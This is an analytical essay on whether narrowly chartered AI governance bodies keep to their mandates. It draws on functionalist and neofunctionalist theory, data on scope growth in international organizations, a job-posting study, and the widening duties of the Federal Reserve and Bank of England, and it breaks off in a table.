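# Whether narrowly chartered AI institutions can stay within their mandates

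## What a narrow charter is and why AI functions might be kept apart

Institutions for governing artificial intelligence (AI) are national or international bodies that do public work such as testing powerful models, setting safety standards, allocating scarce computing power, or hearing complaints from people whom an AI system has wronged. Some exist already, and researchers and governments have proposed many more. The proposals often give each task to a separate body and confine that body to its task in its founding document. This arrangement works only if the bodies stay within their mandates.

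### A town library with a one-line bylaw

Suppose that a town council founds a library with a one-line bylaw, "The library shall lend books to residents." The council is the *principal*, meaning the legislature, government or group of member states that creates an institution and can change its mandate. The *mandate* is the set of tasks and powers that an institution has received from those entitled to give them, here the lending of books. The bylaw is the *charter*, the founding text that states the mandate. For other institutions, the charter may be a treaty, a statute or a government order. The library's charter is a *narrow charter* because it limits the library to one task. A short closed list, such as books, maps and newspapers, would also be narrow. A list that ended with "and other services useful to residents" would not, since almost anything fits under the last item.

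Ten years later an auditor checks whether the library has kept to its job. The bylaw gives her the *formal scope*, the subjects on which the legal texts authorize the institution to work. The timesheets and accounts give her the *operational scope*, the subjects on which it actually spends staff time and money. The bylaw still has its one line, but the timesheets show that a quarter of the librarians' hours go to helping residents with their tax forms. The formal scope can also widen while the operational scope stays the same, as it would have if the council had added the town archive to the bylaw but voted no money for it.

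*Mandate growth* is any widening of either scope, whoever caused it. *Delegated expansion* is growth that the principal ordered or approved in advance, such as the library running literacy classes from September because the council voted for them in March. *Mandate creep* is growth that the principal did not authorize in advance, such as the tax help. Either kind of growth may be worthwhile or wasteful.

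Real cases are harder to classify. Suppose the council finds out about the tax desk, likes it and writes it into the bylaw. The desk began as creep, but a historian who had only the bylaws would see an orderly decision by the council, and legal texts are usually much easier to get than timesheets. Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a mandate has grown. If the librarians start to lend audiobooks, the answer depends on what the council meant by "books".

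### Which AI tasks, and in how many bodies

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions for international AI institutions. Four concern the technology itself: doing safety research, building expert consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and the models themselves. The team, which included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, grouped these functions into four model institutions, each with precedents in other fields.

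| Model institution | Job | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Builds scientific consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little existing research; political pressure on experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Sets standards, helps states apply them, perhaps monitors compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization, International Atomic Energy Agency | Persuading states to join; keeping the right scope as the technology moves |
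| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquires or develops advanced AI and spreads access to it | Gavi (vaccines), the Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank | Spreading dangerous technology along with useful technology |
| AI Safety Project | Carries out technical safety research on a large scale | CERN (particle physics), ITER (nuclear fusion) | Getting access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from the companies |

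Ho and colleagues presented this as an early sketch. They wrote that the functions could be divided in other ways and did not argue that their grouping was the most promising.

*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) puts purpose among the first things the founders of an AI institution must decide. It describes four roles. A coordinator aligns the efforts of others, an analyser gathers information and draws conclusions from it, a developer turns conclusions into policy proposals that governments are likely to adopt, and an investigator checks whether governments and companies obey the rules. Stix applied each role to an imagined European AI Agency, which she thought could well appear within ten years. The agency's name and subject stayed the same, but its powers were quite different in each role. So a charter can limit an institution to AI and still leave its task open, and a founder who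 wants a narrow institution has to define both the subject and the task.

Stix also warned that institutions are hard to change, so early choices limit what governments can do later. Both papers predate most of the AI bodies that governments have founded. They are useful here for their lists of tasks and their reasons for keeping some of those tasks separate.

### The case for separate bodies

The most obvious reason to keep functions apart is expertise, since a body with one subject can hire for it and learn it. Stix expected that an analyser with a single topic would quickly become expert in it, while one with many topics would have to bring in outsiders, which would take time. She similarly argued that the more efforts coordinators take on, the less they add to each and the slower they react.

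Another reason to keep functions apart is neutrality. Ho and colleagues wanted a clear buffer between the experts on their Commission and the policymakers who act for their states' interests, and suggested borrowing the climate panel's aim of being "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". If the people who estimate a risk also decide what states must do about it, every state has a reason to fight over the estimate. Even without open pressure, whoever commissions an analysis can shape the result by how they frame the question, as Stix noted.

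A body that promotes a technology is also badly placed to police it. The Collaborative in the table succeeds when more people use advanced AI, while a compliance monitor must sometimes stop them. If one director ran both, each refusal to certify a system would count against half of the organization's goals. Separation reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. Ho and colleagues found the same tension within the Collaborative, which would have to spread the benefits of powerful systems without spreading dangerous ones, so they thought it would need a clear mandate. Separation also has a drawback. Stix saw an advantage in having one institution both write the rules and investigate violations, since whoever wrote a rule has the best idea of what breaking it looks like, though she left open whether the investigator or another institution should have the power to punish.

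Another reason to keep AI functions apart is to avoid concentrating power. Stix ordered her roles from least to most powerful, and even the weakest, the coordinator, influences which efforts get attention. An agency that held every role would establish the facts, write the rules and decide who had broken them. Stix also listed drawbacks of separation, including the time organizations lose in keeping one another informed and the clutter of having many of them. Whether one central AI body would do better on balance is a large debate of its own.

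Finally, governments may find it easier to agree on something small. Ho and colleagues observed that consensus becomes harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, so a state that would never admit inspectors to its data centers might still join a scientific panel. Six countries created the European Coal and Steel Community by treaty in 1951 to put two industries under common rules, and it eventually developed into the European Union. Its executive, the High Authority, could bind national governments. Lindseth's *Transatlantic Functionalism (and Its Limits)* describes how the apparently technical character of coal and steel helped calm opposition in national parliaments. When a French deputy complained that sovereignty was passing to "a stateless and uncontrolled technocracy", a supporter of the treaty could answer that the High Authority was "merely the organ for the administration of common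 rules". Supporters could not give that answer once European governments turned to pooling their armed forces.

Mandate creep especially weakens this argument. A parliament that accepts an institution because it is small has not agreed to whatever it later becomes, and legislators who have seen one institution outgrow its narrow mandate will probably doubt the next promise to stay narrow.

### Mitrany, Haas and the question of spillover

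In the 1940s and 1950s, people who planned and then studied the postwar international agencies argued about whether a body can keep to one function. The scholar David Mitrany gave an optimistic answer in his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. The League of Nations had failed, and many of his contemporaries wanted a federation of states or a world government. Mitrany thought neither was within reach and instead proposed a set of international agencies, each with one practical function and the powers it required. This approach became known as functionalism. Rosenboim (2013), in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, recounts that Mitrany admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American agency that developed a river basin shared by seven states, and that his ideas later influenced the founding of some of the United Nations' social and economic agencies.

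Mitrany thought the job itself would keep such an agency to its mandate, because experts would work out what the problem required and do that. He called this "technical self-determination", and it is the most criticized part of his theory. Theiler (2022), in *International functionalism and democracy*, agrees with the critics that it was naive, because deciding which needs come first is always contentious. In AI, for example, a laboratory can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous request, but it cannot determine from that measurement alone how often is too often. Theiler argues, however, that one can drop this doctrine and keep the rest of the theory. Institutions may still work best when their form and authority follow their function, provided that nobody expects them to be free of politics.

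Mitrany only partly supported narrow charters. He wanted each agency to have a single function, but he distrusted fixed legal divisions of power and wrote approvingly of agencies whose powers were "determined less by constitutional norms than by practical requirements". He wanted an agency's powers to change as its problem changed. He also saw that founding agreements would have gaps. His remedy, which Lindseth quotes, was to send any new departure, or any dispute over what the existing arrangements meant, to a council of "all governments concerned". Under this arrangement, librarians could reorganize their shelves as they liked but would need a vote of the council to open a tax desk.

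Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave the rival account. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) studied the first years of the Coal and Steel Community and concluded that tasks do not stay apart, because the problems are connected. *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter 2009) explains his reasoning using the same case. A common market in coal and steel depends on moving heavy raw materials cheaply. Separate national transport policies can undo that market, so governments that want it to work come under pressure to integrate transport too. Haas called this an "expansive logic of sector integration". It is usually called *spillover*, and the theory is known as neofunctionalism.

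Neofunctionalists described two other pressures for integration besides connected problems. Companies, trade unions and officials who deal with the new institution start to take further business to it and press their governments for more integration. The institution's staff, who want a larger role, broker bargains in which each government gives something up in one field and gains in another. Later writers called these pressures political spillover and cultivated spillover, and the pressure from connected problems functional spillover. Neofunctionalists also held that institutions, once established, can gradually escape their creators' control.

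The theory has had an uneven history. Integration in coal and steel did lead to the European Economic Community and to Euratom, its counterpart for atomic energy. But Haas at first thought the process was automatic, and predicted that a European political community would emerge before the Economic Community's twelve-year transitional period ended. In 1965 and 1966 Charles de Gaulle, the French president, effectively paralyzed the Community, and by the mid-1970s Haas himself had declared the theory obsolete. It recovered in the mid-1980s, when European integration did. Lindseth adds an objection based on the Coal and Steel treaty. Under Article 95, the High Authority could act in cases the treaty did not cover only if the member governments agreed unanimously, so national ministers could block such action however much spillover pressure built up.

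### What each view predicts for separated AI bodies

On Mitrany's view, a body chartered only to test advanced AI models and publish the results should settle into that work. Its staff would become good at testing, and its operational scope would stay close to its formal scope. The question of whether a model that failed the tests should go on sale would go back to governments, which might give it to another body. Any growth would be delegated expansion in response to changes in the problem.

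On Haas's view, a testing body starts to outgrow its charter with its first serious test. Testers need access to the models, and Ho and colleagues expected companies to resist giving it, since people with access might copy a model or learn how to replicate it. So the testers ask for a legal power to demand access. Test results mean little without an agreed passing mark, and the testers know the most about where it might be set, so they begin to draft standards. Developers change their models after release, so someone must keep checking them, and the testers have the equipment. Companies that already deal with the testing body would rather take their other questions there than to four more agencies. Each step is sensible on its own, but together they leave the body setting standards and monitoring compliance under a charter for testing.

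Ho and colleagues described a mild version of this in their own scheme. They called the Commission and the Safety Project "an obvious pairing" and thought that the Project might gradually take on consensus-building as it summarized research for its own work. They saw this as a convenient way to combine functions, but it also fits Haas's idea of spillover.

An AI charter's scope can also grow in a way that neither theorist had in mind. Ho and colleagues noted that models at the frontier one year are outdated and widely available the next, and cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model of given performance falls about tenfold every two years. A charter covering every model above a fixed level of capability would, within a few years, cover the products of many small companies, even if nobody had amended or overstepped it. Tying the charter to the most advanced models at the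 time avoids this, but older models then drop out of scope while people still use them.

Counting how often mandates grow cannot decide between Mitrany and Haas. Haas's best example, the step from coal and steel to a general common market, went through a treaty that governments signed, so it counts as delegated expansion. Who started the expansion and which direction it took are better evidence. If staff or clients start new work in a neighbouring task and the principal approves it afterwards, that favours Haas. Long periods without growth, or extensions that governments began for their own reasons, fit Mitrany better. Lindseth's history allows for a further outcome, in which there is constant pressure to expand but governments resist it. An observer who looked only at the charter would mistake this for the stability Mitrany expected.

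Both theories should be applied to AI with caution. Niemann and Schmitter point out that neofunctionalism presumes fairly developed, diversified economies and democratic governments, which a worldwide AI body could not count on among its members. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) argue that international governance is social as well as functional, and that its effects depend on how far people see themselves as members of one community. Haas tested his theory on a global body with a defined task, the International Labour Organization, in *Beyond the nation state* (1964). In their introduction to the reissue, Ruggie and three colleagues (2008) report his conclusion that the organization had managed to develop a meaningful body of labour law, but they thought it was more of a special case than Haas had supposed when he chose it.

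## How often the scope of international organizations grows

Mitrany and Haas disagreed about what institutions tend to do, so it helps to know how often the scope of real ones has grown. Some researchers have measured this by reading treaties and other official documents and recording, year by year, which subjects an organization may handle. Others have looked at the work it hires people to do. The two methods give different answers for organizations with narrow charters.

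### Charters from 1950 to 2010

*A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) tracks 76 international organizations from 1950 to 2010. It uses eight legal, financial and organizational indicators to decide which of 25 policy areas, such as health, energy, trade and migration, each organization was responsible for in each year. This mostly measures formal scope.

They also sorted the organizations by how precisely the wording of their founding contracts fixed their purpose. An open-ended contract states a broad aim and leaves the members to fill in the details. The European Union's treaties, for example, refer to "an ever closer union", and Article 352 lets the member governments act toward a treaty goal even where the treaties give them no power to do so, if they are unanimous and the European Parliament consents. A closed contract names a particular problem, such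 as whale hunting or shipping on the Rhine. Hooghe and colleagues called organizations with open-ended contracts general-purpose and those with closed contracts task-specific. *Patterns of international organization* (Lenz, Bezuijen and colleagues, 2014) had already drawn this distinction for 72 organizations. Most narrowly chartered institutions would be task-specific.

| | General-purpose | Task-specific |
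|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 32 | 44 |
| Median number of member states | 10 | 110 |
| Policy areas gained between founding and 2010 (average) | 6.2 | about 1 |
| Policy areas gained per year (average) | 0.185 | 0.022 |

At these rates, a general-purpose organization took on a new policy area about every five years, and a task-specific one about every 45 years. The European Union went from 4 areas to 24, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the general-purpose average would still be about 5.8 without the EU.

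Hooghe and colleagues trace the difference to how much the member states have in common. Countries that share a region, a religion, a legal tradition or a type of government may trust one another enough to sign a contract whose later uses nobody can foresee. They expect to take up new problems, and solving one problem often creates another, as Haas had argued. A hundred countries with little in common each want to know beforehand what they are agreeing to, so they limit the contract to one problem. Their organization adds a policy area only if that problem spreads into the new area.

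Hooghe and colleagues report that the type of contract and the members' shared norms together account for more than half of the variation in scope over time in their statistical models. In the tests of rival explanations in their *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019), an organization near the top of the range on the contract variable had about 7.7 more policy areas than one near the bottom. This variable multiplies the type of contract by the organization's age, so the difference builds up over decades. The same comparison gave a difference of 2.2 areas for shared norms and 2.3 for having trade in the mandate. Whether one powerful state dominated the membership made no reliable difference across the full set.

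This is the best evidence that organizations with narrow charters can keep a narrow formal scope, because it covers sixty years and most of the well-known organizations, and the gap between the two groups is large. It is weaker evidence that the charter's wording keeps the scope narrow, since governments that want a limited organization both write a closed contract and later choose not to expand it. Hooghe and colleagues acknowledge that states anticipate the consequences of their designs, and that it therefore makes little sense to say the contract causes the range of policies in a "before and after" sense, although they refer to the contract's "causal power" in their appendix. A founder who copied the closed wording might not get the same result if the members were less reluctant to expand the organization.

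The 25 policy areas are also coarse because they describe subjects, not tasks. If an institute chartered to test models began licensing them, this count would show no growth.

### The same rules with more staff

An organization can also become more powerful while its legal texts stay the same. Heldt and Schmidtke (2017), in *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, call it formal empowerment when member states change the treaty or the rules, and informal empowerment when the organization acquires tasks, subjects, money or staff under the old rules. Informal empowerment can happen through what they call drift, where changed circumstances give a fixed rule a new effect, or conversion, where officials and governments start to read the rule differently.

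The study tested the idea using the finances and staffing of six organizations: the European Union, the IMF, the World Bank Group, the World Health Organization (WHO), UNESCO, and the World Trade Organization (including its predecessor, the GATT). For each year up to 2015, it scored how freely the rules let the organization raise money and hire, and compared those scores with the organization's actual income and permanent staff.

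The organizations' rules barely changed, but their staffs grew at very different rates. The IMF, for example, gained only one point on a five-point financial scale, in 1962, when it got the right to borrow extra currencies from members. Over the whole period its permanent staff grew from 100 to 2,611, while the World Bank Group's grew from 72 to more than 15,000. UNESCO's hiring rules were as permissive as the IMF's, but its staff grew only from 600 to 1,734 by 2015.

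Staff numbers, however, don't show whether an organization's operational scope has changed, because that depends on what the staff work on. The WHO grew from 259 permanent staff to 6,233, but all of the new staff could have worked on health. Heldt and Schmidtke judged that the overall power of the WHO and UNESCO had stayed roughly constant. They also cite an analysis by Lenz and colleagues, which found that the number of tasks delegated by states hardly changed between 1975 and 2010 for many of the 72 organizations.

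### What organizations hire people to do

In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu (2026), a doctoral candidate at Harvard, used 630,500 job postings to measure how often international organizations expand their scope. The postings, published by 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024, came from official job sites, recruitment platforms and social media. They describe each job's tasks and the expertise it requires, often in more detail than an annual report would.

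Liu classified 3,106 job postings by hand and used them to train a language model, RoBERTa, to sort the rest. The categories were AI, administrative support and the 25 policy areas of Hooghe and colleagues, whose inclusion makes the two measures easier to compare. On postings held back for testing, the model was 95 percent accurate overall, but it found only 73 percent of the postings that Liu had marked as AI. A job that covers agriculture, development and trade counts one third toward each. An organization's focus on each subject is the average across all its postings in a period, so the shares always add up to 100 percent.

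Job postings appear to be a fair guide to the work staff do. Human resources officers told Liu that a misleading posting attracts the wrong people and that internal rules tie staff to the tasks it lists. Member states approve budgets and yearly headcounts but seldom look at individual job descriptions, so the descriptions mostly reflect what managers want done. At the IMF, the subjects of postings also moved broadly in line with those of policy reports. Across organizations, postings matched resolutions and declarations less closely, perhaps because many of those require no staff work. Auditors could use a single institution's postings in the same way.

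Even organizations with a clear specialty spread their hiring widely. Lundgren et al. (2016) name the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a typical task-specific organization. In Liu's data, about 60 percent of its staff work concerned energy, and the other 40 percent concerned subjects such as health, the environment and agriculture. Some of that 40 percent may still fall within the agency's mandate. For example, some of the work classified as agriculture uses nuclear techniques to breed better seeds, which a lawyer might well consider a peaceful use of nuclear technology. The figure is also an average over 18 years, so it doesn't show whether the agency's scope grew.

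Education has been one of the core areas in UNESCO's formal mandate since its founding, but the share of its postings devoted to education has fallen in recent years. Observers often attribute this to the loss of American funding. An organization can therefore withdraw from part of its mandate without changing the text.

### When the work moves, and who moves it

Liu mainly asked why some organizations take up a new problem while others with similar mandates do not. Liu proposed that senior officials look for work that will keep the organization useful to its most powerful member, because their budgets, careers and chances of doing interesting work depend on that state's attention. They expand into a new subject when the leading state cares about it, and retreat when it stops caring.

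To test this, Liu used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change after an event. Suppose the share of hiring devoted to a subject rises from 10 to 35 percent in organizations exposed to the event, and from 10 to 11 percent in organizations far removed from it. The estimated effect is 25 minus 1, or 24 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Liu's version also controls for fixed differences between organizations and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter.

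For AI, the event was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Liu left out organizations that already specialized in AI and divided the others into three groups. The comparison group was 24 bodies with mandates far from AI, including an African bureau for livestock and the United Nations program on HIV/AIDS. The other two groups were exposed to the new problem and differed in whether their leading state, the member with the largest GDP, had started to give AI more priority. Liu measured these priorities mainly by counting references to AI in the state's UN General Assembly speeches before and after the release.

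The organization's focus on telecommunications and AI rose by about 23.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group where the leading state had taken up AI, but did not change significantly where it had not. The rise was also greater where the leading state's economy was much larger than those of the next few members.

Climate work followed a similar pattern. Within a year of the 2015 negotiation of the Paris Agreement, organizations whose leading state had increased its attention to climate raised their own climate focus by about 14 points, while the others did not. In the year after Donald Trump won the November 2016 US election on a platform hostile to climate policy, the climate share of hiring at US-led development organizations fell by about 26 points relative to organizations led by other states. Across all US-led organizations, the fall was 8.6 points and not statistically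 significant.

Liu offers two kinds of evidence that staff rather than governments began the expansions. One is a test of funding. Governments often earmark contributions for a particular purpose, so if they were steering organizations into climate work, the earmarked money should arrive before the hiring. Liu matched the job postings of 90 organizations with 342,812 records of such contributions and found that more climate money in one year did not predict more climate hiring in any of the next three years. The test cannot detect instructions that come without money, such as those from a powerful member's representative on the board.

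The other evidence comes from 14 interviews in 2025 with current and former staff, about half of them senior. Former IMF leaders said that in years without a crisis the institution had to "look for other things to do". An officer at the International Labour Organization recalled a department head who favored climate work because "that is where the future lies, not these labor issues". At the Caribbean Development Bank, staff and many member states wanted to lend to private companies, but Canada, an influential member, was not interested and the idea made no progress. Canada did care about gender, and the bank's work on it grew. The interviews also suggest a limit to the theory, because leading states sometimes object to expansion. American officials repeatedly warned the International Labour Organization against climate projects unrelated to labor.

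### How much weight the AI result can bear

Across all organizations, AI peaked at roughly 0.15 percent of hiring focus, or one or two full jobs in a thousand, so the increase of 23.7 points does not mean that a quarter of all new staff went to work on AI.

Three features of the design reconcile the numbers. First, the 23.7 points cover telecommunications and AI combined, because Liu found too few AI postings to analyze alone and reasoned that organizations might respond through digital policy more broadly. Much of the rise is therefore probably ordinary digital work. Second, each observation is one organization in one quarter, so a small agency counts as much as the United Nations. The UN and its development program supply about half of all postings, and both are in the group whose focus on digital policy did not change. In the group of 48 whose focus did change, no organization supplies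 more than about half a percent of the postings, and all but three averaged at most 15 or so per quarter over the period. If an agency advertises eight jobs and two are wholly about digital policy, its focus is 25 percent. If it had none the quarter before, that is a rise of 25 points. Third, the estimate is relative to a comparison group, so any decline in that group adds to it.

The timing raises more doubt. In an alternative test without a comparison group, Liu estimated a jump of 21 points. Excluding the quarter when ChatGPT was released cut the estimate to about 11 points, with a standard error of 9, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Much of the measured effect comes from that quarter, which would be a very fast response for organizations whose member states approve headcounts a year at a time.

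The group's makeup matters even more, because almost all of its 48 members are European and most are institutions or agencies of the European Union. They include the EU's cybersecurity agency, its data protection board and the agency that runs its large IT systems, all of which did digital work long before 2022. The EU was also negotiating its AI Act at the time, so new digital posts could have resulted from legislation, which would make them delegated expansion. Liu reports that the result holds without the European Commission, but excluding it doesn't remove the influence of EU law on the other organizations. The interviews and the funding test don't help here, because none of the interviewees' listed organizations belongs to the group that moved and the funding test was about climate.

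The argument also depends heavily on the rule for choosing the leading state, which assumes that one member matters most and that it is the one with the largest economy. Under this rule the United States leads the Asian Development Bank, though Liu's own account stresses Japan's influence and describes how the bank made itself "Asia and the Pacific's Climate Bank". For AI, Liu also overrode the speech counts for the United States, China and Indonesia. All three had mentioned AI, but Liu judged that they were not giving priority to governing it through general international cooperation and coded them as uninterested. Liu gives reasons for this judgment, but the United States is the largest economy in most of the big global organizations, including the UN, the World Bank and the IMF, so this one decision determined the placement of much of the second group. The best-supported finding of the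 AI comparison is that European bodies turned toward digital work after 2022 and global ones did not.

The climate results cover a broader set of organizations, but the comparison group for the Paris test has only four. Liu checked whether the groups had followed similar trends beforehand and found no significant difference, but the margins of error were so wide that the check could have missed a large one. The retreat after 2016 matters more for concerns about mandate creep because it suggests that some growth reverses, though that result is strong for only 11 development organizations.

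Postings also cover only new hires, and the makeup of the whole staff changes more slowly. If an organization with 1,000 employees replaces 150 of them each year, and the share of its new jobs that involve climate rises by 20 points, then after a year 30 more people work on climate and the share among all staff has risen by 3 points. Liu found that the Asian Development Bank's total staff followed its new postings with only a slight lag, partly because short contracts are common in international organizations. Where people stay longer, a sharp change in postings would overstate the change in daily work. A topic's share of postings can also rise just because the organization has stopped hiring for something else.

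### Charters and hiring compared

These objections weaken Liu's explanation of why organizations shift their work more than they weaken the finding that organizations do so. The shares of different subjects change considerably from year to year, and the classifier is accurate on most of them. Hooghe and colleagues found that a task-specific organization gains about one policy area in 45 years. Both findings can be true, because an organization's operational scope can change while its formal scope stays the same. The growth rate of formal scope is therefore best read as a minimum for growth in practice.

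The comparison is loose because the formal series ends in 2010, the job postings begin in 2007, and only 52 of the organizations that Hooghe and colleagues tracked appear in Liu's data. Liu compared the two measures for the WHO and UNESCO. Formally, both had kept nearly the same policy areas for decades. Their hiring covered more areas and changed within a few years, although most of the WHO's postings were still about health. Nobody has published the same comparison for all 52 organizations.

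Power seems to affect formal mandates and hiring differently. In the formal data, domination by one strong state did not reliably predict growth, while in the hiring data the leading state's interests mattered a great deal, at least for climate. The measures differ, since Hooghe and colleagues looked at how unequal the members were and Liu looked at what the strongest one wanted. The contrast is still plausible, because amending a charter requires many governments to agree, while a single manager who expects the largest member to approve can rewrite a vacancy notice.

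This pattern fits neither Mitrany nor Haas very well. Liu's interviews support Haas on who starts the expansion, since officials looked for new work before governments asked for it. But Haas thought tasks spread because problems are connected, and climate and development lending were as closely connected in 2017 as in 2015. If development banks did cut back their climate hiring in 2017, they were responding to an election.

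Neither dataset distinguishes mandate creep from delegated expansion. A vacancy for a climate economist looks the same whether the board requested the position, approved it afterward or never knew about it. Telling the two apart requires tracing the statutes and board decisions of individual institutions over time.

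## How central banks gained duties in crises and by statute

Central banks provide a record that hiring data cannot, because their duties come from statutes, published letters and recorded votes. A central bank issues a country's money and sets the short-term interest rate that other rates follow. Most rich democracies give theirs a short list of objectives, chiefly stable prices, and keep ministers from dictating the interest rate. Legislators could accept giving unelected officials that much power partly because the job looked narrow.

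Many central banks do far more now than they did in 2007, and they gained the extra duties in two ways. In crises, banks turned to rarely used powers already in their charters, and legislatures decided afterward how much of this to allow. In calmer years, governments added objectives themselves. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, grew mostly through crises, while the Bank of England grew mostly because governments gave it new duties.

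### An emergency clause from 1932

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows the Fed to lend to borrowers that are not banks. Congress wrote it in 1932, when so many banks had failed that sound businesses could not borrow. Any "individual, partnership, or corporation" could qualify if five members of the Fed's board agreed that circumstances were "unusual and exigent", if no bank would lend to it, and if the collateral satisfied the regional Reserve Bank making the loan. The clause set no ceiling and no end date. The Reserve Banks made 123 such loans in the 1930s, totaling about $1.5 million, and then none for seven decades. In 1991 Congress removed a restriction on the kinds of collateral so that the Fed could help securities firms in a market crash.

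In March 2008 the Fed used section 13(3) to lend about $29 billion to Maiden Lane, a company it had created to take over assets that the buyer of Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, did not want. In September it opened an $85 billion credit line for the insurer AIG and demanded a stake of nearly 80 percent in return. In October it created another company to buy the short-term debt of ordinary businesses, and that company held about $350 billion at its peak. Section 13(3) authorizes only loans, but by lending to companies it had created, the Fed was able to use that power to buy assets.

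Of the conditions in the clause, only the collateral requirement prevented any lending. Fed officials said that Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed the day before the AIG rescue, did not have enough collateral for a loan. The economist Laurence Ball later argued in a book on the case that it did. An outsider can hardly settle this, since the law required only that the collateral satisfy the lender. In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims held that the Fed had no authority to take its shares in AIG, but it awarded the shareholders nothing. Two years later an appeals court threw out the ruling because the plaintiff had no right to sue.

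### What Congress closed in 2010 and in 2020

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rewrote section 13(3) to prevent more rescues like those of Bear Stearns and AIG. The Fed may now lend only through programs with "broad-based eligibility", which excludes any program built to save one company from bankruptcy. It may not lend to insolvent borrowers. The Secretary of the Treasury must approve each program beforehand, and the Fed must report the details to Congress within seven days. Congress left the finer definitions to the Fed, whose 2015 rule treated a program as broad-based only if at least five firms could use it.

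These limits barred the Fed from rescuing individual firms, but still let it support a whole market of any size and lend to a company that buys assets.

The Fed used that room in 2020. On March 23, as the pandemic froze credit markets, it announced that it would buy the bonds of large companies, which it had never done before. On April 9 it added the Main Street program for mid-sized businesses and another program for states and cities. Between the two announcements, Congress passed the CARES Act, which gave the Treasury $454 billion to absorb losses on such programs and named businesses, states and municipalities as the beneficiaries. So most of this counts as delegated expansion, although the Fed announced the bond purchases four days before the act became law.

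The programs used only a small part of their capacity. The Fed bought about $14 billion of corporate debt out of a possible $750 billion. Main Street lent about $17.5 billion out of a possible $600 billion. The municipal program lent about $6.6 billion out of a possible $500 billion, to two borrowers, the state of Illinois and New York's transit authority. The programs had a larger effect than these amounts suggest, however. Companies found it much easier to sell bonds after the March announcement, weeks before the Fed had bought any.

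The Treasury's right to refuse turned out to be the strongest of the 2010 limits. In November 2020, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin declined to extend the programs for companies and local governments past the end of the year and asked the Fed to return the unused money. The Fed said publicly that it would have preferred to keep the programs, but it complied. Congress made the decision hard to reverse with a law signed on December 27, which took back about $429 billion, closed the programs that the CARES money had backed, and barred the Treasury from using its own standing fund to restart most of them. Senator Pat Toomey had wanted the ban to cover "similar" programs too, but the compromise covered only the "same" ones. The Fed therefore could not reopen the Main Street lending program as it was, though it might be able to open something much like it.

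In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed again used section 13(3), with Treasury approval, to lend to banks for up to a year against government bonds at face value. A bank could borrow $100 against a $100 bond whose market price had fallen to $85. Dodd-Frank required the Fed to make sure that its collateral would protect taxpayers, and the Fed reasoned that the banks would owe the money whatever the bonds were worth. The program grew to more than $160 billion and stopped making loans after a year, as announced.

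Both amendments were closely tailored to the previous crisis, but the next one took a different form. The provisions that stopped something were general. One gave an official of the elected government a veto, and others set end dates for programs.

### Purchases that needed no emergency

Most of the Fed's growth came from its ordinary power, under Section 14 of the same Act, to buy and sell government bonds, and bonds that federal agencies guarantee, in the open market. The Fed had long done this on a small scale to steer the overnight interest rate. From late 2008, with that rate close to zero, it bought bonds on a much larger scale to push down long-term rates too, a policy economists call quantitative easing. The Fed pays for a bond by crediting the seller's bank with new deposits at the Fed, known as reserves, so the Fed's assets and debts grow together.

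Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026) puts the Fed's holdings at under $1 trillion before the 2008 crisis, about $9 trillion at their peak in the summer of 2022, and around $6.8 trillion in October 2026. Holdings rose in steps, passing $2 trillion by the end of 2008 and reaching about $4.5 trillion in 2014. They fell below $4 trillion in 2019, then passed $7 trillion within months of the pandemic's arrival.

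Section 14 has none of the limits in section 13(3). The Fed needs neither an emergency nor the Treasury's approval, and the law sets no ceiling or end date. Between February 2020 and their peak, the Fed's holdings rose by about $4.8 trillion. The three kinds of program that Congress worked to close in December 2020 had lent or spent less than one percent of that amount.

A minor law made the Fed's larger balance sheet sustainable. Reserves on this scale would once have driven the overnight rate to zero and kept it there. In 2006 Congress agreed to let the Fed pay interest on reserves from 2011, mainly as a relief to banks, and in October 2008 it brought the date forward. The Fed could then hold trillions in bonds and still raise interest rates, because no bank would lend to others for much less than the Fed was paying. Banks and their regulators adapted to the abundant reserves. When the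 Fed shrank its holdings in 2019, overnight lending rates jumped that September and it started buying again. Reuters reported in 2026 that the Fed could not shrink its holdings much further without risking another jump, unless it changed how it steers interest rates and regulators let banks keep less emergency cash.

Whether the Fed's mortgage bond purchases were mandate creep depends on how one reads its mandate. Congress told the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices and allowed it to buy these bonds, so on one reading the Fed used a legal tool to pursue its assigned goals. But buying trillions of dollars of mortgage bonds makes home loans cheaper relative to other loans, and elected politicians usually decide who gets cheap credit. Congress did not authorize the Fed in advance to favor home loans in this way, nor did it vote to stop the practice. The European Central Bank,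 whose treaty forbids it to finance governments, had to defend similar purchases in court for years. An AI institute would have the same latitude if its charter named a broad goal, such as reducing the risks of advanced AI, and left the means open.

### Objectives added to the Bank of England

The government gave the Bank of England most of its added duties. The Bank of England Act 1998 gave a new Monetary Policy Committee control over interest rates, with price stability as its primary objective and support for the government's economic policy as a secondary one. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023) describes how much the Bank had taken on since then.

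| Committee of the Bank | Objectives in statute | Further matters it must weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary Policy | Price stability; then the government's economic policy | A four-part economic strategy, including energy security and net zero emissions; the Financial Policy Committee's actions |
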